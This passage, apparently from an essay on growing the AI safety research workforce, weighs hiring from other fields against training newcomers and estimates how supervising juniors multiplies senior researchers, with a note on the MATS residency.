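Hiring from other fields makes the most sense for skills those fields already teach well, such as managing people, securing computer systems and designing experiments. Nathan Labenz gave the example of a co-founder of the AI Underwriting Company, who had spent years at the consulting firm McKinsey. Some work, such as developing methods for controlling AI systems that may be working against their operators, is better suited to training people, because hardly anyone outside the field has the relevant knowledge and nobody has twenty years of experience in it.

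The two approaches also reinforce each other if the people who come in supervise juniors. Under the model's assumptions, someone who supervises three juniors for four years produces 1.8 new senior researchers, so the field ends up with nearly three senior people instead of one. MATS promises its residents independence and doesn't say they have to supervise anyone. That makes sense while they are still learning the field, but a resident who kept working alone afterwards would do much less to relieve the shortage.
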